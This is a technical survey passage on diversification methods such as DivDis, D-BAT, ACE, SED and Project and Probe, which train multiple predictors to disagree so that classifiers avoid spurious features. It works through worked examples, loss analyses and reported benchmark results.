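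DivDis can correct a bad start because joint training allows both heads to change. The pair of mixed rules has a mutual information of 0.085 and label frequencies of 25% and 75%, so with a balanced prior, both target terms penalize it.

### ACE: confident disagreement on part of the target data

The user gives ACE only a lower bound, r, on the mix rate, which Daniels and colleagues define as the share of target inputs on which the candidate concepts imply different labels. With two concepts, the mix rate is one minus the target data's spurious ratio, the share of inputs on which the spurious and intended rules agree. In the cow example, the mix rate is 0.5.

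For two heads and binary labels, a training step on a batch of n target inputs goes as follows:

1. For every input, compute the probability that the heads answer (0, 1), which is p₁(0)p₂(1), and the probability that they answer (1, 0), which is p₁(1)p₂(0).
2. For each of these two patterns, select the k inputs with the highest probability, where k is nr/2 rounded down. For a batch of 64 this gives 16 inputs per pattern at r = 0.5 and three at r = 0.1.
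3. Use the pattern as a pair of labels. On the inputs selected for (0, 1), train the first head toward 0 and the second toward 1, and do the reverse on the inputs selected for (1, 0).
4. Apply no target loss to the remaining inputs, and make a new selection in the next batch.

If g = (g₁, g₂) stands for a pattern, the target loss is

Σ_g (λ_g / k) × Σ_{x selected for g} [ −ln p₁(g₁ | x) − ln p₂(g₂ | x) ],

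and the heads' ordinary source losses are added to it. This is a form of self-training, in which a network's own predictions serve as labels. Two heads that start from different random weights differ slightly, and the procedure amplifies the difference where it is already largest. The bound starts at zero and rises in equal steps to r, so early training uses only the few inputs on which the heads differ most. This gradual increase helped a great deal when r was 0.5 and the true mix rate was low, and only modestly when r was 0.1.

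Unlike DivDis, training with labels of 0 and 1 rewards confident predictions. The loss on a selected input is 0.21 if each head gives its assigned label a probability of 0.9, and 1.39 if both heads are undecided. Daniels and colleagues also credit these fixed labels with making joint training stable, since neither head's target depends on the other's changing output within a step.

In the cow example, a head that uses s and a head that uses c produce each of the two patterns on a quarter of the target data, so with r = 0.5 their loss reaches zero once they are certain. The pair of mixed rules can't reach zero loss, because one rule predicts "cow" on both kinds of mismatched photograph and the other predicts "camel", so only one of the patterns occurs.

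That protection depends on the patterns being about equally common, and they often aren't. In a face dataset that Daniels and colleagues used, one pattern made up 49% of the target data and the other 1%. Equal quotas would force false labels onto many inputs, so they instead rank all combinations of input and pattern together and take the most probable ones. This variant did better on their unbalanced datasets and worse on the balanced ones. But it also gives the pair of mixed rules a loss of zero, so the loss no longer distinguishes that pair from the pair of clean rules.

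The definition extends to more heads, but F binary heads have 2^F − 2 patterns with at least one disagreement, or 6 for three heads and 30 for five. All the experiments used two heads and two labels.

Daniels and colleagues compare the three objectives by whether the correct pair of concepts gives the target term its lowest possible value. It does so for DivDis only if the concepts are independent on the target data, for D-BAT only if they differ on every target input, and for ACE as long as the assumed share of each pattern is no higher than the true one. In the cow example, DivDis and ACE pass this test and D-BAT fails.

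The test is less damaging to D-BAT than it sounds because it leaves out the source loss. When α is below 2 and the first predictor is certain, the animal rule's answers still minimize the full D-BAT objective. Passing the test is also a weak guarantee because, as Daniels and colleagues note, ordinary training passes trivially.

### What none of the three terms can detect

All three target terms depend only on the predictors' predictions. Suppose the target photographs come from a new camera and their brightness is unrelated to the ground or the animal. A network that detects the new camera could classify source photographs by the ground and target photographs by brightness, predicting "cow" for the bright half and "camel" for the dark half. This rule fits every source label. On the target data, it has zero mutual information with the ground rule, disagrees with it half the time, and produces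 both of ACE's patterns equally often, so each objective scores it as highly as the animal rule.

Pagliardini and colleagues say their method fails in this way when telling source from target inputs is easier than learning a second feature. Daniels and colleagues list as a limitation of ACE that its predictors can disagree based on unrelated features. The choice of objective can't remove the problem, because the network learns the animal rule only if that rule is easier to learn than one like the brightness rule, and that depends on the target data and the network.

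### Losses that fail to maximize disagreement

Disagreement on each example is either 0 or 1, so gradient descent cannot optimize it directly, and every method substitutes a smooth loss. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether minimizing the substitute also maximizes the actual number of disagreements. In the paper's setting, a predictor should agree with a reference predictor on source data and disagree with it on target data. A loss is Bayes consistent if minimizing it always gives the best possible trade-off between these two goals, assuming unlimited data and a network that can represent any function. Two published losses are not Bayes consistent when there are more than two classes.

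One of them comes from Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*. Their aim was to detect when a deployed classifier meets data it can't handle. They train new classifiers that agree with it on the training data and disagree with it on the new data, and an unusually high rate of disagreement is the warning sign. With two classes it is enough to flip the labels. For K classes, where y is the deployed classifier's answer, they used

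−(1/(K − 1)) × Σ_{k ≠ y} ln p_k,

which is lowest when all the other classes are equally probable.

A calculation with ten classes shows that the even spread causes the failure. Suppose an input can occur in both datasets, and that agreeing on it has a total weight of 0.3 and disagreeing has 0.7, after accounting for how common the input is in each dataset and for the coefficient on disagreement. The predictor should disagree. But the combined loss, −0.3 ln p_y − (0.7/9) × Σ_{k ≠ y} ln p_k, is minimized when p_y = 0.3 and each of the other nine classes has a probability of about 0.078. Class y is still the most probable, so the predictor agrees. More data would not change this, because the error is in the loss itself.

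With K classes, the loss fails when the value of agreeing divided by the value of disagreeing lies between 1/(K − 1) and 1. This range is empty for two classes. The other faulty loss, which Rosenfeld and Garg had used to bound a model's error on new data, fails over a narrower range, from 5/9 to 1 for ten classes.

Marchant and colleagues instead propose −ln(1 − p_y), which lowers the probability of y without specifying how the rest is distributed. They present a proof that this loss, combined with cross-entropy on the source data, is consistent for any number of classes. The proof seems to have a gap when there are more than two classes, because it assumes that another class has the highest probability whenever p_y is below one half. In the example, the new loss again sets p_y to 0.3. It no longer favors spreading the remaining 0.7 evenly over the other nine classes, but that spread still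 minimizes the loss, and y then has the highest probability.

This loss worked better in the paper's experiments. It found at least as much disagreement as Rosenfeld and Garg's loss in almost 80% of 130 combinations of dataset shift and model. In a test with five grades of heart disease and only ten new samples, it detected a harmful shift with an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.82 for Ginsberg and colleagues' loss. Neither experiment tested whether the disagreeing predictor had learned an intended feature.

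Marchant and colleagues say that D-BAT's loss has no formal guarantee, but they did not prove D-BAT inconsistent. The loss is closely related to the proposed replacement, −ln(1 − p₂(k)), because D-BAT's multi-class formula with a given k reduces to it when the first predictor is certain that the answer is k. Marchant and colleagues' analysis does not cover mutual information. The result is mainly a warning to anyone who writes a new multi-class loss, because spreading probability over all the other classes is harmful even though it looks harmless.

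### Cost and settings

| | DivDis | D-BAT | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of training | All heads together | One model after another | Both heads together |
| Cost | About twice an ordinary training step, for any number of heads | A full training run for each model | One run, with a source batch and a target batch per step |
| Most labels in the experiments | 3 | 65 | 2 |
| Main settings | λ₁, λ₂ and the label-frequency prior | α | The lower bound r and the loss weight |

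D-BAT's loss is a sum over single inputs, so it works with batches of any size. DivDis and ACE need many target inputs at once to estimate shares or rank inputs, which is awkward when a model fills most of the available memory. For language models, Daniels and colleagues first computed outputs for the whole batch without gradients, then recomputed small parts of it with gradients.

The settings are a harder problem than the amount of computation, because the natural way to choose them is by accuracy on labeled target data, which is scarce in the cases these methods are meant for. Pagliardini and colleagues chose α by validation accuracy, and for Waterbirds the labeled validation images came from the same distribution as the target data. Lee and colleagues found that DivDis settings with high accuracy on held-out source data also had high worst-group accuracy on the target data, which suggests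 that source labels could be enough for choosing settings.

Daniels and colleagues reply that this should fail under complete correlation, where a purely spurious predictor is perfectly accurate on the source data. Their objection is convincing because Lee and colleagues' Waterbirds evidence comes from the ordinary version of the benchmark, where the correlation is incomplete.

For ACE, Daniels and colleagues select settings by the total loss on held-out source and target inputs, which requires no target labels. This loss tracked test accuracy almost perfectly for ACE, but for DivDis and D-BAT it tracked accuracy well only when the mix rate suited the method. They train with a range of values for r and choose the highest one that doesn't noticeably raise the validation loss. They knew the true mix rates when they set the cutoff for a noticeable rise, so the cutoff may not work on new data.

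Ginsberg and colleagues avoid tuning the disagreement weight by setting it to 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of target inputs. With 100 target inputs, disagreeing on all of them counts for 100/101, less than one correct source label. This reasoning holds when counting right and wrong answers, but cross-entropy can grow without limit, so the rule doesn't strictly guarantee that source accuracy comes first. It would still be a sensible first value to try for D-BAT, where the alternative is a search over six orders of magnitude.

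DivDis is the easiest choice when the labels are binary and the two rules are roughly independent in the target data. Its main risk is that the heads learn a blend of the two rules. D-BAT is better tested on problems with many classes, and it suits problems where one feature is so easy to learn that the first model will use nothing else. ACE fits best when the rules differ on only a small part of the target data, provided the user can set a safe lower bound on the size of that part.

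## Choosing the unlabeled inputs on which predictors must disagree

Training for disagreement can separate two rules only if the target data includes inputs on which they give different answers. To separate the animal rule from the ground rule, the data must include cows on sand or camels on grass, and whoever collects it must anticipate that need.

A user who suspects that predictors rely on the ground in cow photos can look for photos of cows on beaches. A user without a specific suspicion can collect unlabeled inputs from wherever the system will run and hope that the correlation breaks there. Both approaches need some foresight about deployment. In the chest-drain case, X-rays taken on admission, before any treatment, would include collapsed lungs without a drain, while more X-rays from the same archive would mostly show the same correlation. Neither approach helps with a feature that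 predicts the label in both the source and the target data, such as a scanner that the hospital keeps for its sickest patients.

### The condition in D-BAT's theorem

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that, under simple assumptions, disagreement leads to the other feature. In the notation of the cow example (c for the animal, s for the ground), their Theorem 3.1 assumes that c = s in all source data, that the first predictor has learned to use s alone, and that the target data consist of the two mismatched combinations in equal numbers. The second predictor must fit the source labels, which fixes its answers for cows on grass and camels on sand. Its D-BAT loss on the target data is then

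½ × [ −ln p₂(cow, given a cow on sand) − ln p₂(camel, given a camel on grass) ].

This is lowest when both probabilities are 1. The second predictor therefore labels all four combinations by the animal.

The proof needs target data that include both cows on sand and camels on grass. If the data include cows on sand but no camels on grass, the loss does not constrain the prediction for a camel on grass, so the animal rule does no better than the rule that predicts "camel" only for a camel on sand. Pagliardini and colleagues call the requirement that features appear in new combinations "counterfactual correlations".

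The proof also assumes that the target data contain no matched photographs. For a photograph of a cow on grass, the source labels force both predictors to answer "cow". If both are certain, D-BAT's loss for that photograph is −ln 0, which is infinite. Real target data nearly always contain some matched inputs, so the share of such inputs matters.

### The spurious ratio

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) calls the share of matched inputs the spurious ratio, r. (OOD means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.) Completely correlated source data have r = 1. At r = 0.5 the spurious rule is right half the time, and at r = 0 it is always wrong.

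If cows and camels are equally common, and so are grass and sand, the mutual information between the animal rule and the ground rule is

I = ln 2 − H(r), where H(r) = −r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

The table shows what this means for a second predictor when the first one follows the ground with certainty.

| r | Mutual information between the two rules | What a second predictor must do to be independent of the first | D-BAT's second predictor keeps the source labels if |
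|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | Follow the ground on half of the mismatched photographs | always |
| 0.25 | 0.131 | Follow the ground on a third of the mismatched photographs | α < 4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | Follow the animal | α < 2 |
| 0.75 | 0.131 | Mislabel a third of the matched photographs | α < 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.693 | Mislabel half of the matched photographs | α < 1 |

The third column follows because two predictors with balanced binary answers are independent when they agree on exactly half of the inputs. A second predictor that fits the source labels already agrees with the ground rule on the matched photographs. If these make up less than half of the target data, the second predictor must also agree with the ground rule on some mismatched photographs to be independent of it, and the ground rule is wrong on those. At r = 0, DivDis penalizes the animal rule as much as a copy of the ground rule.

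If we repeat the earlier D-BAT calculation for a general r, the correct label of a matched photograph has probability 1/(1 + αr), which is below one half when α exceeds 1/r.

### Tests at different ratios

Benoit and colleagues prove a similar result for the earlier example of points in a square. For both objectives, they train the predictors one after another and assume that the first follows the spurious rule. DivDis's second predictor is again the diagonal blend at r = 0 and the intended rule at r = 0.5. D-BAT's second predictor is the intended rule at r = 0 and the exact opposite of the spurious rule at r = 0.5.

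The opposite of the spurious rule gets every training label wrong, which is strange for a method meant to fit the source data. The proof allows only probabilities of 0 and 1, so a single target point on which the predictors agree makes D-BAT's penalty infinite, which outweighs any number of errors on the source data. Benoit and colleagues say that for predictors with intermediate probabilities, the result also requires a large enough α, which is consistent with the last column of the table. This part of the result comes from giving the penalty too much weight, and a user could detect the problem by checking accuracy on the training labels.

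The image experiments are better evidence that the ratio matters. Benoit and colleagues used Shah and colleagues' images of a digit joined to a car or a truck. Digit and vehicle were completely correlated in the source data, and the ratio varied in the target data. On balanced test images, the better of the two predictors was most accurate at r = 0 for D-BAT and at r = 0.5 for DivDis. At other ratios, accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower, and both methods approached chance as r approached 1. Pairing the digits with coats and dresses gave the same pattern.

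D-BAT's α in these experiments was 5, which in the cow example would be too high for any r above 0.2. The high α can't fully explain the pattern, because it remained when Benoit and colleagues chose the best α separately for each ratio. But D-BAT can still work at r = 0.5. Pagliardini and colleagues paired digits and vehicles at random in their own target data, which gives a ratio of 0.5, and D-BAT reached 73.3% accuracy where ordinary training reached 50%.

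On a larger dataset of celebrity faces, CelebA, the exact ratio mattered much less. The task was to predict hair color when gender was the spurious feature. Benoit and colleagues report these average accuracies:

| | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6% | 82.8% | 74.6% |
| DivDis, trained in sequence | 84.8% | 86.1% | 73.2% |

Each method did best at the predicted ratio, but by less than two points. With no mismatched faces, average accuracy was 10 to 13 points lower. The differences in worst-group accuracy could be larger than these averages show.

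Unbalanced groups may explain why DivDis did so well at r = 0. Daniels and colleagues calculate the ratio that makes two rules independent when their answers are not split evenly. In their version of the CelebA task, dark-haired women far outnumber blond men, so both rules give nearly constant answers on a target set of only mismatched faces. The mutual information between the rules is then about 0.10, compared with 0.69 for balanced groups, so DivDis's penalty on mutual information does little to rule out the intended rule. If Benoit and colleagues kept similar proportions, r = 0 was not a hard case for DivDis.

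Daniels and colleagues ran their own comparison on six datasets with complete correlation, including one language task. They varied the mix rate (1 − r) from 0.1 to 1. On average, DivDis again did best at r = 0.5 and D-BAT at r = 0. ACE with an assumed lower bound of 0.1 on the mix rate beat the other methods when the true rate was 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the true rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, ACE was the best method at mix rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly at lower rates.

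Mix rates are probably usually low in practice, because a correlation that is perfect in the training data is unlikely to disappear completely elsewhere. At r = 0.9, the mutual information between the two rules in the cow example is 0.37, so DivDis strongly penalizes the correct pair. Benoit and colleagues suggest collecting target data with a suitable ratio, or combining the two losses based on an estimate of r.

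If an ordinary classifier follows the spurious rule, its accuracy on the target data is r, so labeling 100 randomly chosen target inputs is enough to estimate r to within about ten percentage points. The estimate applies only to the spurious rule this classifier has learned, and another network may learn a different one.

### Target data from a different setting than the test data

Inputs from the deployment setting are sometimes unavailable in advance, so Pagliardini and colleagues tested whether D-BAT still works with unlabeled data from elsewhere. On the two sets of joined images, they replaced the lower half of each target image with an object from a category outside the task. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for cancer detection, they used images from a hospital other than the test hospital. The table gives the accuracy of a single model.

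| Task | Substitute target data | Ordinary training | D-BAT, target data like the test data | D-BAT, substitute target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit joined to a coat or dress | Digits joined to other clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit joined to a car or truck | Digits joined to frogs, cats and other objects | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Camelyon17 | Another hospital's images | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

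With substitute data, D-BAT kept most of its benefit on the clothing and tissue images and about a third of it on the vehicles. On Office-Home, a set of photographs and drawings of household items, it scored 51.7%, the same as ordinary training. The two scores on colored digits, 90.2% and 90.1%, are nearly equal but not comparable, because the task with substitute data had only five classes instead of ten.

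It's unclear how the disagreement term raised accuracy on Camelyon17 by 8 to 13 points. The best weight α there was 10⁻⁶, the smallest value tried. At that weight, the term can noticeably affect only source examples that the network already classifies with almost complete certainty.

In the target images of frogs and cats, the object carries no information about the digit, so a predictor that uses only the object will agree with the digit rule about half the time. To disagree on every target image, a predictor must read the digit and reverse its answer whenever the object isn't a vehicle. This rule fits all the source labels and minimizes D-BAT's loss, but it scores only 50% on the test images, where every object is a vehicle. The 58.0% result suggests that the networks learned something close to this rule.

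### Predictors that tell source inputs from target inputs

The reversing rule is an example of the failure described earlier for photographs from a new camera. The choice of unlabeled inputs can make such a shortcut harder to learn. If the source and target photographs come from the same cameras, seasons and file formats, a cow on sand differs from the source photographs only in its combination of animal and ground, so a network has to recognize the animal to distinguish the photograph from the source data. If the target photographs come from another camera, the network may be able to distinguish them by sensor noise alone.

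This is one reason to be careful with results on artificial benchmarks. In Waterbirds and the joined images, the source and target data combine the same kinds of parts in different ways and differ in little else. Target data from a new hospital usually also differ from the source data in many ways unrelated to the two rules.

A user can check for the problem by training a small classifier to separate source inputs from target inputs. If it succeeds on matched photographs alone, it must be using some difference other than the new combinations, and the predictors may be disagreeing because of that same difference. Daniels and colleagues suggest, but did not test, adding a penalty on the distance between the network's internal representations of the two datasets. Such a penalty could also do harm, because the network should represent a cow on sand differently from any source photograph.

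### Disagreement on hard training examples

Several methods do not need a separate target dataset. The most direct one searches for a small change to a training input that makes two predictors disagree. Pagliardini and colleagues made this work on two-dimensional points. They report that it fails for deep networks on images, because tiny pixel changes can alter a network's prediction without involving a different feature.

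Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, instead train the predictors to disagree on the training examples they find hard. Their method, SED, applies D-BAT's loss to every training example with a weight that depends on ℓ, the ensemble's current loss on that example:

w = ℓ / (mean of ℓ over the batch)².

If four examples have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.7, the mean is 0.5, so the easy examples each get a weight of 0.4 and the hard one gets 6.8. The average weight in a batch is one divided by the mean loss, so it is small early in training, when a high loss is weak evidence that an example is hard, and grows as the ensemble improves. To save time, SED compares only one random pair of predictors per batch. With five predictors, this cut the time per pass through the data from 585 to 53 seconds.

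SED assumes that the training set already contains some of the inputs that will cause trouble in deployment. Ordinary Waterbirds meets this condition, because a classifier that relies on the background gets exactly those training images wrong that break the correlation. Rubinstein and colleagues trained ensembles of four on it and measured worst-group accuracy:

| | Best member, chosen with test labels | Average of the members |
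|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.5% | 72.0% |
| D-BAT | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| DivDis | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| SED | 83.5% | 80.6% |

D-BAT and DivDis used the validation images as target data, while SED had only the training images. SED's result is good for a method with less information, but it doesn't show how SED would perform under complete correlation, where the ground rule classifies every training photograph correctly. The hard examples would then be hard for some other reason, such as poor lighting or a wrong label, and forcing disagreement on them would not reveal the animal rule.

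The method can also make predictors disagree on ordinary inputs, because the hard examples come from the same distribution as the rest. One strongly diversified version, tuned to detect corrupted images, classified only 1.0% of ordinary ImageNet validation images correctly. Rubinstein and colleagues acknowledge they have not established when the method should help.

ImageNet has a thousand classes and no single known shortcut, so it's hard to say which unlabeled images would break its correlations. This is a good reason to look for an alternative to target data. D-BAT's accuracy was almost identical with two different sets of unusual images. DivDis's accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, was 41.8% when its predictors were trained to disagree on ImageNet-R itself and 45.2% when they were trained to disagree on the other set. Unlabeled data from the test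 distribution are evidently not always the best choice.

### Images from a partly trained generator

A generative model might supply the missing combinations of features. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into images that resemble its training set. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023) trained such models on images whose features were completely correlated. After the right amount of training, the models produced some combinations that were absent from the data. *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (2023) describes an earlier version of the approach.

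On a dataset of colored shapes, a generative model with very little training produced many new combinations of features, but the images were poor. With more training, the images improved and new combinations became rarer. With still more, the model reproduced the training distribution almost exactly, including its correlation. Scimeca and colleagues counted the new combinations with a classifier trained on the full, uncorrelated dataset, which a real user would not have.

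They then trained ensembles of 100 networks to disagree on the generated images, using five disagreement losses. Without disagreement, all 100 networks followed the easiest feature. The table shows the largest share of networks that any of the five losses moved to another feature, both with the generated images and with real images that broke the correlation.

| Dataset and easiest feature | Real images | Generated images |
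|---|---|---|
| Colored shapes (color) | 16% | 11% |
| UTKFace, faces (ethnicity) | 38% | 23% |
| CelebA, faces (pale skin) | 14% | 9% |

Generated images thus provided roughly 60% to 70% of the effect of real ones. The effect was modest even with real images, and Scimeca and colleagues overstate it when they say the method is enough to remove dependence on shortcuts. A two-stage procedure needs only one good predictor out of the 100, so a small share of good predictors can still be useful. But in the colored-shapes data, at most two networks in 100 came to rely mainly on shape, which would be a problem if shape were the intended feature.

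Many of the networks also stopped fitting the source data. In the ensembles reported in the right-hand column, average accuracy on images like those in the training set fell from 100% to about 78% for the shapes, from 92% to 82% for UTKFace and from 86% to 65% for CelebA. A loss adapted from DivDis preserved more accuracy on the shapes and on CelebA, but with generated images it moved only 6%, 2% and 0% of the networks.

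This approach assumes that an undertrained generator will recombine features that are correlated in training but not in deployment. It may not, since the generator learns from the same correlated images as the classifier. Generated images also tend to have visible flaws, and a network can use these flaws to tell them from real photographs and disagree with the other predictors only on the generated images. This may partly explain why generated images worked less well than real ones.

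### Corrupted training images

Blurring the training images takes much less computation than training a generator. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (Anumasa, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for satellite images. They attached five heads to a frozen network and blurred each training image with a probability of 30%. The heads had to classify the sharp images correctly and make different predictions on the blurred ones.

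Anumasa and colleagues chose blur by testing which corruptions made five independently trained networks uncertain. The entropy of the networks' average prediction was 0.08 on clean images, 0.10 after a 90-degree rotation and 0.75 after strong blur. The networks also disagreed far more on blurred images. Anumasa and colleagues do not assume that blurred images resemble deployment data. They wanted to recognize unfamiliar images, not to recover an intended rule. With three networks of five heads each, training for disagreement raised the AUC for detecting images from another dataset from 95.1% to 97.1%, while accuracy on the original task stayed at about 98%.

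Blur would not help with the cows and camels, because a blurred photograph of a cow on grass still shows a cow on grass, and the spurious ratio of the target data stays at 1. Strong blur may even hide the animal but leave the color of the ground visible. Choosing a corruption by how much existing networks disagree has the same weakness as query by committee when all the networks classify by the ground. Cutting out the animals and pasting them onto other backgrounds, as Sagawa and colleagues did with birds to make Waterbirds, would break the correlation, but it requires knowing in advance which two features to separate.

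## Choosing the network: separate models, shared features and frozen pretrained features

Even with well-chosen target data, several rules fit the source labels and disagree with the ground rule. Which of them training finds depends largely on the network. There are three common designs:

| | Separate models | Heads on a trainable backbone | Heads on a frozen backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | D-BAT | DivDis | SED |
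| Cost of one more predictor | A full training run | One small layer | One or two layers |
| Rules a predictor can learn | Any that the architecture can represent | Simple functions of features that training can change | Simple functions of the features from pretraining |

Separate models usually start from pretrained weights too, but training can then update every layer of each one. Rubinstein and colleagues made SED practical on ImageNet partly by training only the last two layers of each predictor.

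### What a head can represent

Let φ(x) be the list of numbers, or features, that the backbone computes for an input x. A linear head computes w · φ(x) + b and predicts "cow" if the result is positive. In a ResNet-50, a common image network, φ(x) has 2,048 features, so each binary head adds 2,049 parameters to the backbone's roughly 25 million.

All the heads take the same φ(x) as input. If a cow on sand and a camel on sand have identical features, each head must give both images the same label, whatever the training objective. Separate models avoid this limit because one can learn features of the ground and another features of the animal. A trainable backbone can also avoid it, since the disagreement term changes φ along with the heads, but φ must then encode both kinds of feature.

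The limits of linear heads can also be useful. The brightness rule described earlier classifies source photographs by the ground and target photographs, which come from a new camera, by their brightness. Suppose φ holds the ground, the brightness and the camera as three separate features. A linear head must give the ground more weight than the brightness to follow the ground in the source photographs, but less weight to follow the brightness in the target photographs. The camera feature cannot change these weights because it only adds a constant. No linear head can therefore learn the brightness rule while this backbone is frozen. A separate model or a trainable backbone still could, by building a feature that combines brightness and camera. Real pretrained features are rarely so cleanly separated, so freezing the backbone probably gives only partial protection.

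### Many classifiers with dissimilar gradients

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, trained between 8 and 96 small classifiers in parallel, with an optional shared backbone. They measure the similarity of two classifiers g₁ and g₂ at a feature vector h = φ(x) by the dot product of their gradients,

s₁₂(h) = ∇g₁(h) · ∇g₂(h),

where ∇g is the gradient of the score for the classifier's top class. The full loss is

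Σ_i (source loss of g_i) + λ × Σ_{i≠j} Σ_k s_ij(h_k),

where k runs over the training examples. The penalty resembles the squared cosine of Ross and colleagues and likewise needs no target data. But it doesn't divide by the lengths of the gradients, so classifiers can also lower it by becoming less sensitive to every feature.

The reason for using gradients is an approximation. Near a training point h_k,

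g(h) ≈ g(h_k) + (h − h_k) · ∇g(h_k).

The source labels push the first term toward the same value for every classifier, so any difference between the classifiers' predictions must come from the gradients.

Teney and colleagues tested the method on collages of four tiles: a handwritten digit (MNIST), a house number (SVHN), a garment (Fashion-MNIST) and a car or truck (CIFAR-10). In the source data, any one tile is enough to determine the label. In each of the four test sets, only one tile still indicates the label. For each test set, the table gives the accuracy of the classifier that did best on it (oracle selection).

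| | Digit | House number | Garment | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary networks with different seeds | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8 classifiers with the penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 96 classifiers with the penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Ordinary training when only that tile is informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

All the ordinary networks relied on the digit. For each of the other tiles, some classifiers trained with the penalty learned to use it. A classifier that did well on one test set was typically near chance on the other three.

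These classifiers read pixels directly, so the collage results don't show how well the method works with frozen features. Teney and colleagues used frozen ResNet features for two sets of more realistic images, and the gains there were small. On BAR, where the task is to recognize six activities in unfamiliar places, the accuracy of the best of 64 classifiers rose from 64.9% to 67.1%. An existing penalty that shrinks each classifier's scores without comparing classifiers reached 67.0%, so diversity may have contributed little. Teney and colleagues also chose the weight λ for BAR using accuracy on the test set. On PACS, which has objects in four visual styles, the best classifier's average accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.2%.

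Classifiers can have dissimilar gradients without learning different features. When Teney and colleagues trained collage classifiers one after another, each new one used another pixel of the same digit. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) found that even 1,024 classifiers trained with the squared-cosine penalty averaged only 71.9% accuracy across the four test sets. The paper then added a penalty on any part of a gradient that points away from the ways natural images vary, which it estimated from unlabeled images. Eight classifiers trained with both penalties averaged 76.2%, and further fine-tuning raised that to 84.8%. Frozen ResNet features gave similar results on the collages, with higher overall accuracy.

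The 2022 paper also warns against training a shared backbone with a gradient penalty. The backbone could encode the ground in two identical features, and each head could use a different one. The heads' gradients would then be (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular, but their answers would be identical. DivDis doesn't have this problem because it uses mutual information to compare the answers directly.

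### Project and Probe

A user with a few labeled target inputs can combine features instead of choosing among finished predictors. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Project and Probe*, do this in three steps:

1. Run every source and target input through a frozen pretrained backbone once and store the features. In the main experiments there are 1,024 per image.
2. Project: using the source data, find the direction in feature space that best predicts the label. Then find the best direction perpendicular to it, and continue until there are d directions.
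3. Probe: compute each labeled target input's score along the d directions, and fit a linear classifier to those scores.

Suppose the features are an animal score, which averages +1 for cows and −1 for camels, and a ground score, which averages +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The animal is harder to recognize, so its score has a noise variance of 4, compared with 1 for the ground. If the noise is Gaussian and independent, the best source direction weights each score in proportion to one over its variance, which gives (1, 4), mostly the ground. The perpendicular direction is (4, −1), mostly the animal. A cow on sand averages 1 − 4 = −3 along the first direction, which wrongly indicates a camel, and 4 + 1 = 5 along the second, which correctly indicates a cow.

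Both directions put some weight on the ground. Adding four times the second to the first gives (17, 0), which puts no weight on it. The probe can learn this combination if it has enough labels, but a method that only picks one of the two predictors cannot.

The example depends on one feature being harder to read than the other. If both scores were equally noisy, the first direction would be (1, 1) and the second (1, −1). Matched photographs in each class average zero along (1, −1), so nothing in the source data would lead the project step to keep that direction. Complete correlation is therefore still a problem for the method when the intended and spurious features are about equally easy to read.

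Keeping few directions reduces the number of target labels needed, at the risk of losing the intended feature. Chen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − p and up to constant factors, the excess error on the target data is at most

‖(I − Π_d) w*‖ + (√d + B√ln(1/p)) / √M.

Here w* is the best linear classifier for the target data, Π_d projects onto the d chosen directions, B bounds the loss and M is the number of labeled target inputs.

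The first term is the bias, the part of w* that the chosen directions miss. In the example, with w* = (1, 0), it is 0.97 for one direction and zero for two. The second term is the variance, which comes from fitting a classifier to few labels. With 32 labels, reducing d from 1,024 to 16 lowers √(d/M) from 5.7 to 0.7. If the target distribution is close to the source, the first direction may be enough, but a larger shift calls for more. This matches the experiments, where one direction worked well on Waterbirds images that followed the usual correlation, but images that broke it needed more directions and more labels.

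Chen and colleagues report improvements of 5 to 15% over earlier approaches such as a standard linear probe, which fits one linear classifier to all the features. The gains were smaller on two larger datasets, where the method had one, two or five labels per class. Its gains over the standard probe were 0.4 to 4.1 points for recognizing animals and 2.1 to 4.7 points for classifying land use in satellite images. Requiring perpendicular directions mattered most under large shifts, where a version without the requirement often learned only shortcuts.

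The label counts understate how many labels a user would need, because Chen and colleagues chose d and the other settings with a separate set of labeled target data. But training takes very little computation once the features are stored, and nearly 30,000 runs took less than a day on four ordinary processors.

### Features that a frozen backbone has discarded

The main objection to freezing the backbone is that no head can recover information the backbone has discarded. A backbone trained on everyday photographs may respond strongly to a chest drain but hardly at all to the faint line at the edge of a collapsed lung. The heads could then disagree about many things, but none would detect the collapsed lung, and adding heads or improving the objective wouldn't help.

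Freezing a backbone after training it on the source data seems even riskier, because networks tend to learn easy spurious features first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves this for the early stages of training in a simplified model. When the ground and the animal are completely correlated in the source data, a network that has already learned the ground gains little on that data by also learning the animal.

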